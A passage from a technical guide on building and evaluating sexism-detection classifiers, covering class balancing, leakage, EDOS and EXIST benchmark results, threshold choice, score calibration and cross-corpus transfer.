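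Balancing also raises the classifier's scores. Training on equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments, or weighting the loss equivalently, multiplies the odds of the sexist label by 10,602 / 3,398, or 3.12, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 24% chance that a comment is sexist. For a comment with a 30% chance, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.34, which gives a score of 0.57, and the classifier flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

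The distortion is greater when sexism is rarer. If only 1% of the texts in a corpus are sexist, a text that scores 0.9 from a classifier trained on balanced data has about an 8% chance of being sexist, assuming the texts are otherwise like the training data. Balancing changes the order of the texts much less than it changes their scores, so lowering the threshold often works as well as balancing. Researchers can also correct the scores after training.

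### Splits, seeds and duplicates

Researchers should split the labelled texts into a training set, a development set for choosing the settings, and a test set to use once at the end. Kirk and colleagues split EDOS 70:10:20 and allowed each team two submissions on the test set, the second only in case of an upload mistake. Without such a limit, teams could try many versions and report the one that scored best by chance.

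The same luck affects development scores, since the best of 96 combinations of settings scores highest partly because it happens to suit the development tweets. De Paula and colleagues' separate English and Spanish models had accuracies of 0.782 and 0.790 on held-out training tweets, but a combined accuracy of 0.774 on the test set. Some of that drop may have come from the test set's Gab posts, since the training set had none.

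Two training runs with otherwise identical settings give different classifiers if they use different random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the output layer's starting weights, the order of the training texts, and which parts of the network a technique called dropout switches off during training. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they trained it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set. To compare two methods fairly, researchers should run each with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Samory and colleagues instead repeated their experiments on five random splits of the data, which also shows how much the results depend on which texts are in the test set.

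The size of the test set also limits how accurately F1 can be measured. If precision and recall on the sexist class are both about 0.80, a macro F1 of 0.87 on the 4,000 EDOS test comments has a standard error of about 0.006. Two systems tested on the same comments make many of the same mistakes, so the comparison between them is somewhat more exact than this standard error suggests, but a lead of half a point (0.005) could still easily be due to chance.

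Leakage occurs when information about the test texts gets into training. Retweets and copied jokes are the usual cause, because a classifier that has memorised a joke in training will also recognise it in the test set. Kirk and colleagues therefore removed duplicates before choosing comments to label. Several minimally edited examples can come from the same original, so all versions of a text should go into the same set. If a program instead assigns each version at random to a 70/30 split, two edited versions of the same text will end up in different sets 42% of the time.

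Combining datasets can reintroduce duplicates. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added EXIST 2024 data to their EXIST 2025 training set, but the organisers had used the same 3,260 English and 3,660 Spanish training tweets in both years. The 2024 data also included 1,038 development tweets, the same number as in 2025. If the researchers trained on those tweets and then used the 2025 development set to decide when to stop, they were checking the model on tweets it had already been trained on. This would make early stopping unreliable, but it wouldn't inflate their final result, because the organisers hadn't released the test labels.

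### Scores on EDOS

The 84 entries in the 2023 competition had a median macro F1 of 0.832, and the middle half scored between 0.80 and 0.85. *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth, 2023) describes a majority vote among several fine-tuned BERT-style models that scored 0.839, slightly above the median. The winning team combined the large version of DeBERTa with a model pre-trained on tweets and scored 0.875. The second- and third-place teams both scored 0.874, and one of them used only DeBERTa models and the labelled EDOS data.

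All the leading systems combined several models, but this usually improves results only slightly. De Paula and colleagues' best single approach had an accuracy of 0.782 on EXIST 2021, and their best combination reached 0.790.

The top ten EDOS systems all got the same 162 test comments wrong. About 100 were sexist comments that they missed, and the rest were non-sexist comments that they flagged as sexist. The missed comments included backhanded compliments, jokes, irony and rarer insults such as "hag". The wrongly flagged comments included complaints about how men treat women and neutral descriptions of men's groups. Kirk and colleagues re-read 100 of the 162 comments and found that some had been labelled wrongly. If the same share of all 162 were wrongly labelled, there would be about 39 labelling mistakes. That is only 1% of the test set, so there was still room for better systems.

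Khan and colleagues improved on the 2023 results by using a language model to write additional training material. They took the training comments that DeBERTa had misclassified and used the model to analyse each one's tone, stereotypes and likely intent. They added the analysis to the comment and trained on the combined text. For "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible", the added analysis was that the comment implies most women aren't sensible. The final system takes a vote among three models: DeBERTa, a combination of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters.

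They report a gain of 1.5 points on the yes-or-no task, but their final score of 0.882 is only 0.7 points above the 2023 winner. The 1.5 points is close to the improvement in one of the three models, the combination of DeBERTa and RoBERTa, which rose from 0.859 to 0.873. The full system scored 2.2 points higher than the same vote without the additional material. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the analyses, because asking a language model for more examples like those in the training set raised the vote's score from 0.860 to 0.878. The remaining 0.4 points are too few to show that the analyses are better than plain extra examples.

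Khan and colleagues also found that DeBERTa was more than 90% confident in most of the wrong answers they examined. A moderator who sent only the uncertain cases for human review would miss those errors.

### Adapted large language models

The best recent scores come from much larger models that researchers have fine-tuned for the task. Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu (2025), in *Mario at EXIST 2025*, took first place on majority labels in the 2025 competition with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They adapted it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each weight matrix:

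adapted matrix = original matrix + *B* × *A*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. Tian and colleagues gave *B* 16 columns and *A* 16 rows. For an original matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. Doubling or quadrupling the number of columns and rows raised F1 on the development tweets by at most 0.3 points.

They also found that adding Spanish tweets to the English training data raised F1 on English tweets from 0.847 to 0.863. A project with few labelled English texts may therefore benefit from labelled texts in another language. The result may depend on the model, since multilingual BERT did slightly worse than separate English and Spanish models in de Paula and colleagues' 2021 tests.

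Alajmi and Pergola started with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Plain fine-tuning gave it a macro F1 of 0.782 on EDOS, lower than a standard DeBERTa's. With more training datasets, a class-weighted loss and a tuned threshold, it scored 0.899. The class weights would have been almost equal, so they can't have contributed much to that gain. Most of it probably came from the extra data and the threshold.

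They then added a second stage for texts on which the fine-tuned model had low confidence. A 70-billion-parameter language model judges each of these texts in six roles, including a linguist, a lawyer and a woman who has experienced sexism, and writes a discussion among the roles and a summary. Another model of the same size makes the final decision. This raised the EDOS score to 0.921. The second stage may work less well with other classifiers, because it can only correct errors made with low confidence, and Khan and colleagues found that DeBERTa made most of its errors with high confidence.

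The EXIST figures are F1 on the sexist class, and the EDOS figures are macro F1. Most of the figures in the table come from Alajmi and Pergola's comparison.

| System | EDOS | EXIST 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted without examples | 0.731 | 0.704 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | – | 0.780 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, best entry | – | 0.800 |
| DeBERTa (base), fine-tuned | 0.824 | – |
| Best 2023 entry | 0.875 | – |
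| Khan and colleagues, three models | 0.882 | – |
| Tian and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 0.817 |
| Alajmi and Pergola, Llama 3.2 3B, plain | 0.782 | 0.760 |
| The same, with extra data and tuning | 0.899 | 0.809 |
| The same, with the second stage | 0.921 | 0.823 |

EXIST 2026 had no text-only task, so there are no newer results from the competition to compare with these.

The low scores for GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from late 2025, understate what prompting can do. The prompt asked only whether a text was sexist or not sexist, without giving the dataset's definition. EXIST, for example, counts a woman's account of harassment as sexist, so a model loses points if it reasonably answers "not sexist". When Alajmi and Pergola tested prompts for the second stage, adding a definition raised the ordinary-person role's score from 0.459 to 0.561 on ICM, the measure EXIST uses for its rankings. No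 other single change to that prompt improved the score as much.

### Accuracy against cost

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoder models, which turn a text into numbers without generating new text. On EXIST 2025, the best encoder was 1.7 points behind Tian and colleagues' Llama. On EDOS, Khan and colleagues' system was also 1.7 points behind the tuned Llama 3.2 3B, although its vote includes a large language model. The best 2023 entry, which used only encoders, was 2.4 points behind the same Llama. These gaps are smaller than the differences among encoders, since the median 2023 entry was more than four points below the winner.

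LoRA has greatly reduced the memory and time needed to train large models. Tian and colleagues needed 12 GB of graphics memory and six hours per task with it, compared with 32 GB and 24 hours for training all of Llama's weights. But they still had to train 134 million parameters, more than the smaller version of BERT has in total.

A larger classifier also takes more computation to run after training. The computation per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Llama 3.1 8B needs about 73 times as much as the smaller BERT. Alajmi and Pergola's second stage makes nine calls to 70-billion-parameter models for each text. Using it on a tenth of the 377,808 songs in Betti and colleagues' corpus would take about 340,000 calls.

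The extra accuracy can be worth the price for a few thousand posts, or for moderation decisions where each error matters. For several hundred thousand texts, a large encoder such as DeBERTa is usually the better choice, and the money saved can pay for more labelled examples.

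## Choosing the decision threshold

The usual decision threshold is 0.5. This is right if the scores are accurate probabilities and wrongly flagging a text does as much harm as missing a sexist one, but often neither is true.

### How the threshold affects precision and recall

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes some flags and adds none, because the classifier had already flagged every text that scores above 0.7. The number of sexist texts doesn't change, so recall either falls or stays the same.

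Raising the threshold usually increases precision, because texts with lower scores are usually less likely to be sexist, but the effect depends on which flags it removes. If a classifier flags ten texts and seven of them are sexist, its precision is 0.70. If a higher threshold removes two wrong flags, precision rises to 7 of 8, or 0.88. If it removes one correct flag instead, precision falls to 6 of 9, or 0.67.

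Precision falls when the classifier gives some of its highest scores to harmless texts. This can happen when those texts contain a word that was common in sexist training examples. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites evidence that classifiers relying on keywords can be overconfident when a familiar keyword appears in an unfamiliar kind of text. A song in which friends use a slur affectionately might score 0.99, which is too high for any practical threshold to remove the flag.

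### Three thresholds on 190 songs

Betti and colleagues tested their lyrics classifier on 190 songs from an existing dataset, whose labels make 77 of them (40.5%) sexist. A song's score here is the highest score of any group of four lines in it. They published precision and recall at three thresholds, and only one set of whole numbers fits the rounded figures:

| Threshold | Sexist, flagged | Sexist, missed | Non-sexist, flagged | Non-sexist, not flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
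|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 54 | 23 | 33 | 80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.725 | 53 | 24 | 25 | 88 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 42 | 10 | 103 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Flag every song | 77 | 0 | 113 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.725 removes nine flags, eight of which were wrong. Raising it further to 0.90 removes another 33, but 18 of those were correct, and they make up nearly a quarter of all the sexist songs.

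Betti and colleagues used 0.725 because it gave the highest F1. The macro-averaged precision of 0.73 in their main text comes from this threshold.

An F1 of 0.68 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every song already gives 0.58. The F1 of flagging everything depends only on the base rate:

F1 = 2 × base rate / (1 + base rate)

At a base rate of 5%, flagging every song would score an F1 of 0.10, and 0.68 would be an excellent result. F1 can also give a less useful set of flags a higher score. The 0.90 threshold scores slightly lower than flagging every song, but 35 of its 45 flags are right, while 113 of the 190 flags are wrong when every song is flagged. Most people would find the smaller set far more useful.

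The sample is also small. At 0.725, precision and recall both have 95% confidence intervals of about plus or minus 0.10, so the true precision could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.78. At 0.90, the interval for precision is about plus or minus 0.12, because it is based on only 45 flags. The advantage of 0.725 over 0.50 depends on the nine songs that score between them. Removing flags raises F1 here only if fewer than about a third of the songs no longer flagged are sexist, as explained below. If the true share were exactly a third, a sample of nine would still contain at most one sexist song about 14% of the time, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

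Betti and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 190 songs they used to measure performance. The threshold that scored best therefore did so partly by luck, as happens when choosing the best of many training settings. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, call this a winner's curse.

The problem is worse when sexist texts are rare. A very high threshold may then flag only a handful of texts, and if one or two of them happen to be sexist, it can have the best F1 in the sample. Lipton and colleagues simulated a classifier whose scores were random. The best policy for such a classifier is to flag everything, but when positive examples were rare enough, the threshold with the best F1 on the sample flagged only a small fraction of the examples, even when there were a million of them.

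Cross-validation avoids most of this without needing more labels. A researcher could choose the threshold on 152 of the songs, measure performance on the other 38, and do this five times so that each song is in the test group once.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

The threshold with the highest F1 suits someone who values precision and recall equally. Lipton and colleagues proved that for calibrated scores, this threshold is half the highest F1. Scores are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that, for example, about 70% of the texts scored 0.7 are sexist.

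The result follows from another way of writing F1:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all sexist texts)

F1 is twice the number of correctly flagged texts, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of sexist texts. Flagging one more text, with a probability *p* of being sexist, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. In a large corpus, this raises F1 only if *p* is more than half of the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated scores is never above 0.5.

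Under this rule, the decision about one text depends on the others in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule flags an item with a 10% chance of being positive if it is the most likely positive in its batch. If every other item in a large batch has a 50% chance, the threshold is about a third, so the rule does not flag the same item. This dependence is acceptable for a researcher describing a corpus, but a moderator would find it hard to defend removing a post because of what other people wrote.

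Maximising macro F1 can also give absurd results for rare classes. Lipton and colleagues tried it on a program that tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. The program had learned almost nothing about some rare terms, so applying them very freely gave the highest macro F1, and more than a third of the test articles were given tags such as "Platypus". The same could happen with the rarer types of sexism in EDOS, some of which have very few training examples.

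The threshold may matter less when comparing groups than when reporting totals. In the full corpus, Betti and colleagues flagged 36.7% of songs by male solo artists at a threshold of 0.50, 30.0% at 0.725 and 11.9% at 0.90. The figures for female solo artists were 25.0%, 19.6% and 7.8%. The men's share is about 1.5 times the women's at every threshold, although both shares fall by a factor of about three between 0.50 and 0.90.

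A moderator may prefer to set a minimum precision and use the lowest threshold that meets it, since that gives the highest recall. Of the three thresholds tested on songs, only 0.90 reaches a precision of 0.75, and it misses more than half of the sexist songs. Its measured precision of 0.78 is also compatible with a true precision of 0.66. At the same measured precision, the test would need more than 700 flagged songs for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 0.75.

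The third option is to put a cost on each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that a program should make whichever decision has the lower expected cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, this gives:

threshold = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 0.8 if wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as leaving a sexist one up, and 0.2 if the reverse is true. This threshold doesn't depend on the other texts or on how good the classifier is, unlike the one that maximizes F1.

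The formula needs calibrated scores. Without them, we can simply add up the costs on a labelled sample, which for the 190 songs gives:

| Costs | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.90 | Flag every song | Flag no songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost 1 | 56 | 49 | 52 | 113 | 77 |
| A wrong flag costs 4, a miss costs 1 | 155 | 124 | 82 | 452 | 77 |
| A miss costs 4, a wrong flag costs 1 | 125 | 121 | 178 | 113 | 308 |

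When one error is four times as serious as the other, none of the three thresholds does better than ignoring the classifier. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a more extreme threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.30, might do better. But a threshold that gives a good F1 score can be a poor choice when one error is more serious than the other.

Elkan also recommends adjusting the threshold instead of balancing the training classes, because balancing had little effect on the methods he studied, mainly decision trees and Bayesian classifiers. His paper is much older than BERT, but adjusting the threshold has a practical advantage for BERT too, because a user can do it in seconds without retraining the model.

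### Inflated scores

The best F1 on the 190 songs was 0.68, so with calibrated scores the best threshold would have been about half that, 0.34. The best threshold was actually 0.725, which suggests that the scores are much too high.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a version of their theorem for scores that aren't calibrated. At the best threshold, whatever its value, the odds that a text is sexist are:

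odds = correct flags / (correct flags + wrong flags + misses)

For the songs this is 53/102, or odds of 0.52, which is a probability of 34%. So if 0.725 is the best threshold, a song that scores 0.725 has only about a one in three chance of being sexist.

A single threshold chosen on a small sample is weak evidence, but the confusion tables contain better evidence. The difference between one threshold and the next gives the number of sexist songs in each range of scores:

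| Song's score | Songs | Labelled sexist | Share sexist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 103 | 23 | 22% |
| 0.50 to 0.725 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.725 to 0.90 | 33 | 18 | 55% |
| Above 0.90 | 45 | 35 | 78% |

If the scores were calibrated, the shares of sexist songs in the last three rows would be at least 50%, 72.5% and 90%. That would make at least 69 of these 87 songs sexist, but only 54 are. The gap is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

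Part of the inflation probably comes from using the highest-scoring group of lines. A long song has many groups, and any one of them can push its score up.

Inflated scores don't necessarily make a classifier less useful. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that puts texts in the right order can reach the best possible F1 with a suitable threshold.

 It does break any rule that treats the scores as probabilities, including the cost formula.

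### When sexist texts are rarer

A threshold chosen on one corpus can work badly on another simply because sexist texts are less common there. If each threshold keeps the recall and false positive rate it had on the 190 songs, precision changes with the base rate as follows:

| Base rate | Precision at 0.50 | At 0.725 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5% (the test songs) | 62% | 68% | 78% |
| 20% | 38% | 44% | 56% |
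| 10% | 21% | 26% | 36% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

If 5% of texts were sexist, six out of seven flags at the 0.725 threshold would be wrong, because the classifier also flags 22% of the texts that are not sexist. To get precision back to 68% with the same recall, this false positive rate would have to fall to 1.7%.

The scores themselves also need correcting when the base rate changes. Elkan proved how to do this for two classes, and Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give the same correction for any number of classes. For a score *p*, an old base rate *b* and a new base rate *c*:

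corrected score = *p* × (*c*/*b*) / [*p* × (*c*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist texts gives a post a score of 0.9, and 5% of posts on the platform are sexist. Then *c*/*b* is 0.1 and (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*) is 1.9, so the corrected score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.19), or 0.32. A post would need an original score of 0.95 to have a 50% chance of being sexist.

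The base rate explains only a little of the inflation in the song scores. If the lyrics classifier was trained on balanced classes, as in Samory and colleagues' experiments, correcting for the 40.5% base rate lowers a score of 0.725 to 0.64, which is still far above 0.34.

The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated for the old base rate, and that only the proportions of sexist and non-sexist texts have changed, while the texts within each class look the same as before. Alexandari and colleagues compare this to a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the symptoms stay the same. The second assumption is reasonable for the same platform a month later, but poor for a move from tweets to songs, where sexism may be expressed quite differently.

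If nobody knows the new base rate, an algorithm can estimate it from unlabelled texts. It corrects the scores using a first guess, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested this on a hate speech dataset, varying the class proportions. They used Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of options without training on the task. The method reduced Jev's calibration error by 1.8 percentage points, but the error had been about 28 points even before the proportions changed. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped far more.

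### Calibrating the scores

Neural networks tend to become overconfident during training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by making its scores more extreme. In one of their image experiments, this stage of training reduced the error rate on test images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse. The version of a classifier with the best accuracy or F1 may therefore be overconfident.

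The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's totals for sexist (*s*) and not sexist (*n*) by a single number *T*:

score = e^(*s*/*T*) / (e^(*s*/*T*) + e^(*n*/*T*))

For example, totals of 1.5 and −0.7 give a score of 0.90 without scaling and 0.75 with a *T* of 2. A program picks the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled texts not used for training. Temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes, because the larger total stays larger.

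For the same reason, temperature scaling can't fix the song scores. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever the temperature, so no *T* can turn 0.725 into 0.34. Alexandari and colleagues found a similar problem in image classification, where temperature scaling often left some classes with probabilities that were too high or too low on average. They got better results by adding a correction for each class. With two classes, this amounts to an older method called Platt scaling:

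score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × (*s* − *n*) + *b*))

Here *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and *b* moves them all up or down. For example, with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.63, a score of 0.725 becomes 0.34 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.64. In practice, a researcher would fit *a* and *b* to labelled songs.

The choice of calibration texts matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues assume that these texts come from the same source as the texts the classifier will later score. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested what happens when the sources differ. They fine-tuned BERT on three language tasks and tested each version on data similar to its training data and on a harder or different dataset for the same task.

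They measured expected calibration error. A program sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the label the classifier chose, so a text with a sexism score of 0.1 has a confidence of 0.9. It then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The results, in percentage points, were:

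| Task | Similar data | Different data | Different data, temperature scaling | Different data, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow logically from another? | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 2.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Which ending makes sense? | 2.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 5.7 |

On similar data, temperature scaling reduced the error to about 1 point on all three tasks. It helped less consistently on different data (a lot in one case, slightly in another and not at all in the third) because Desai and Durrett had fitted the temperature to the original data. The best temperatures for the original data ranged from 0.99 to 1.34, while the different datasets needed 1.41 to 3.61.

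Label smoothing instead changes the training target for the correct label from a probability of 1 to 0.9, which discourages extreme scores. This helped on all three datasets that differed from the training data, but raised the error on similar data to between 6 and 10 points. It makes the most sense when someone expects to use a classifier on unfamiliar text and can't label any of it.

None of those tasks involved abusive language, where calibration can be poor even on familiar data. Iqbal and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of DeBERTa to sort posts into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The model was at least 90% confident in its predictions for 54.1% of test posts from the same dataset, but only 84.2% of those predictions were right. Disagreement among annotators may be part of the reason, since a classifier can't reliably predict labels they found hard to agree on.

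The safest approach for a new corpus is to label a few hundred of its texts and fit Platt scaling to them. The sample has to be random, or weighted to correct for how it was chosen, because otherwise *b* will reflect the wrong base rate.

### Two thresholds and a second opinion

A user can also set two thresholds. The classifier flags texts that score above the upper one, clears those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a person or a larger model.

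If the scores are calibrated and the reviewer is always right, costs determine both thresholds. Clearing a text without review is cheaper when its score times the cost of a miss is less than the cost of a review. Flagging it without review is cheaper when the chance that it isn't sexist, times the cost of a wrong flag, is less than the cost of a review. This gives:

lower threshold = cost of a review / cost of a miss

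upper threshold = 1 − cost of a review / cost of a wrong flag

If either kind of error is five times as bad as a review, the reviewer should see every text with a score between 0.2 and 0.8. If a review is more than half as bad as either kind of error, the lower threshold is above the upper one and reviewing isn't worthwhile.

If a reviewer read only the songs that scored between 0.50 and 0.90, they would read 42 of the 190 songs. If they agreed with the labels every time, precision would rise to 0.84 (54 of 64), recall would be 0.70, and F1 would be 0.77, a large improvement on 0.68 for reading 22% of the songs. But 33 of the 49 errors at the 0.725 threshold would remain, because the reviewer would not see the 23 sexist songs that scored below 0.50 or the 10 non-sexist songs that scored above 0.90.

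The second stage of Alajmi and Pergola's system works this way, with a panel of large language models as the reviewer. Before sending any texts to the panel, they applied temperature scaling to their fine-tuned Llama classifier and chose the decision threshold that gave the best macro F1 on the development data. This threshold was usually between 0.3 and 0.6.

Their measure of confidence is the larger of the two class probabilities, so the middle band is always centred on 0.5. That is awkward when the decision threshold is not 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3 and a minimum confidence of 0.7, for example, the panel would see a text that scored 0.69 but not one that scored 0.29, although the second is much closer to the threshold. Centring the band on the decision threshold would send the panel the texts that score closest to it.

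A larger model can also make some decisions worse. When Alajmi and Pergola used the panel to sort sexist EDOS comments into the eleven finer types, results improved greatly for several rare types, but F1 for comments defending the mistreatment of individual women fell from 0.41 to 0.19. The test set had only 21 such comments, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the fine-tuned classifier had learned how the annotators distinguished blaming a victim from neutrally describing a risk, while the panel applied other interpretations. Giving human or model reviewers the annotators' guidelines and some of their borderline decisions should reduce this problem.

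## Measuring the loss on a new corpus

Correcting precision for a new base rate assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same on the new texts. To check this, a researcher has to label some texts from the target corpus and compare the labels with the classifier's flags.

### The transfer test

The researcher first freezes the classifier's parameters, decision threshold and any text cleaning as they were on the source corpus. They then draw a random sample of the target corpus and have people label it. The labellers should follow the same definition of sexism and the same instructions as for the training texts, because otherwise a change in labelling will look like a loss of performance. They also shouldn't see the classifier's scores, which could influence them.

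The threshold stays fixed because choosing a new one would use labels from the new corpus. A researcher can still adjust it later, but must then measure the improvement on other labelled texts or by cross-validation.

The sample has to contain enough sexist texts to measure recall. If recall is about 0.70, a sample with 100 sexist texts gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.09, while one with ten gives plus or minus 0.28. When 5% of a corpus is sexist, finding 100 sexist texts requires labelling about 2,000 texts.

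Labelling a larger share of the flagged texts than of the others makes better use of the labellers' time. Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 100,000 texts, and people label 300 of the flagged texts and 700 of the others, both chosen at random. If 120 of the 300 are sexist, the corpus contains about 2,000 correct flags. If 14 of the 700 are sexist, the classifier has missed about 1,900 sexist texts, and its recall is 2,000 / 3,900, or 0.51. That estimate is rough because it depends heavily on those 14 texts. The true recall could be from about 0.41 to 0.69.

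The researcher should also remove any texts that appear in both corpora. Pamungkas, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Misogyny Detection in Twitter*, trained classifiers on several sets of English tweets and tested each on the others. They found that 489 tweets in the training data of HatEval, a competition on detecting hate speech, were also in the test data of IberEval, a competition on detecting misogyny. They removed these tweets before training, because a classifier that had memorised them would have seemed to transfer better than it did.

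### Poor transfer or a harder corpus

The simplest measure of the transfer loss is the classifier's score on the source corpus minus its score on the target. This can mislead, because some corpora are harder than others for any classifier. When Pamungkas and colleagues trained BERT on the HatEval tweets about women, it had an F1 of 0.664 on HatEval's own test tweets and 0.815 on IberEval's, which is a gain of 15 points instead of a loss.

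A second comparison explains the gain. BERT trained on IberEval's own tweets scored 0.838 on the same test, so IberEval was simply easier, and the HatEval classifier did slightly worse there than one trained for the purpose. The two comparisons fit together like this:

source result − transfer result = (source result − target-trained result) + (target-trained result − transfer result)

The first bracket estimates how much harder the target corpus is. The second estimates how much performance the classifier lost because it learned from other texts. This can be called the recoverable loss, since training on the target corpus would recover it. From HatEval to IberEval, the first bracket is −0.174 and the second is 0.023.

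The target-trained result is only a rough guide to how hard a corpus is, because it will be too low if there are few labelled target texts to train on. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained separate hate speech classifiers in 14 languages and found that the Arabic and Indonesian ones did better on Persian texts than the Persian one. But the Persian classifier had only 2,060 training texts, while the other two had about 9,000 each. With equal amounts of data, the Persian classifier might have come first.

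Both the source result and the target-trained result can also be too high, because a classifier can learn quirks of the dataset it was trained on. *MISO-BR* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese misogyny dataset that combines texts from an older dataset with new tweets. The new tweets were found by searching for misogynistic vocabulary, so they account for a disproportionate share of the misogynistic texts. Part of the classifier's score of 0.833 could therefore come from recognising which collection a text belongs to. The paper recommends testing classifiers on each collection separately. It also suggests training a second classifier to guess which collection a text came from. If the second classifier does much better than chance, the 0.833 is doubtful.

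Samory and colleagues found a similar problem in the older tweets they relabelled. With the original labels, a program that flagged every tweet containing a gendered word such as "mother" scored a macro F1 of 0.73. A classifier's score will fall when it is moved from such a dataset to a less artificial one, even if it detects sexism as well as before.

A change in the base rate can also look like a transfer loss. If the base rate fell from 10% to 1%, the macro F1 of the invented classifier from the first section would fall from 0.80 to 0.59, even though its recall and false positive rate would not change. Researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing recall and false positive rates directly, or by recalculating the source F1 at the target's base rate.

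### Results for sexism and misogyny

Samory and colleagues tested classifiers on questionnaire statements they had collected from psychologists. Models trained and tested on the older tweets had an F1 of over 0.90. On the questionnaire statements, the best BERT classifier reached 0.63, and the best model trained on the statements reached 0.72. The loss is therefore at least 27 points. Training on the statements recovers 9 of these, and the other 18 or more come from the statements being harder to classify.

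That calculation is only approximate, because the results above 0.90 came from models trained on the older tweets alone, while the BERT classifier that scored 0.63 was trained on a mixture of all the datasets, including some questionnaire statements. The classifier's loss on an entirely new kind of text could be larger. Samory and colleagues also trained a word-count model only on the older tweets, with their original labels, and it had an F1 of 0.42 on the statements. Guessing would score about 0.50 if half the statements were sexist.

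The statements may also seem harder to classify than they are because there were so few to train on. Only 228 of the 764 were non-sexist, so a balanced set could contain at most 456 statements.

A classifier's score can drop almost as much without a change of corpus. Word-count models trained on the older tweets scored about 0.90 on ordinary test tweets, but below 0.70 when Samory and colleagues replaced the non-sexist test tweets with minimally edited examples.

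Results from Pamungkas and colleagues show how much transfer varies even when every text is an English tweet. The table gives BERT's F1 on the class each dataset was built to detect. The Waseem column uses the sexism labels from Waseem and Hovy's 2016 dataset, EVALITA is another misogyny competition, and OffensEval covers all offensive language. The last row is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

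| Trained on | IberEval (misogyny) | EVALITA (misogyny) | Waseem (sexism) | HatEval (hate against women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IberEval | 0.838 | – | 0.348 | 0.634 |
| EVALITA | – | 0.682 | 0.430 | 0.651 |
| Waseem | 0.327 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| HatEval | 0.815 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.664 |
| OffensEval | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.476 | 0.599 |
| Flag every tweet | about 0.56 | about 0.63 | about 0.37 | about 0.60 |

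The classifier trained on HatEval transferred well to the two misogyny datasets. On EVALITA, it matched the classifier trained on EVALITA itself. The organisers of these three datasets collected and labelled their tweets in the same way, so this is close to the easiest kind of transfer.

The classifiers trained on the Waseem and IberEval tweets each failed to transfer to the other dataset, although sexism and misogyny are closely related. On the IberEval tweets, the Waseem classifier had a precision of 0.864 but a recall of only 0.201, so it missed four-fifths of the misogynistic tweets. Checking only the tweets it flagged would not have revealed this, because most of those flags were correct. A transfer test therefore has to include texts that the classifier didn't flag.

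The classifier trained on HatEval is only 7 points better than flagging every tweet, so a small recoverable loss on that corpus is weak evidence of successful transfer. Three of the four transferred classifiers come within 7 points of it. The OffensEval classifier found 99.5% of the hateful tweets with a precision of 0.429, and about 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so it was flagging nearly every tweet.

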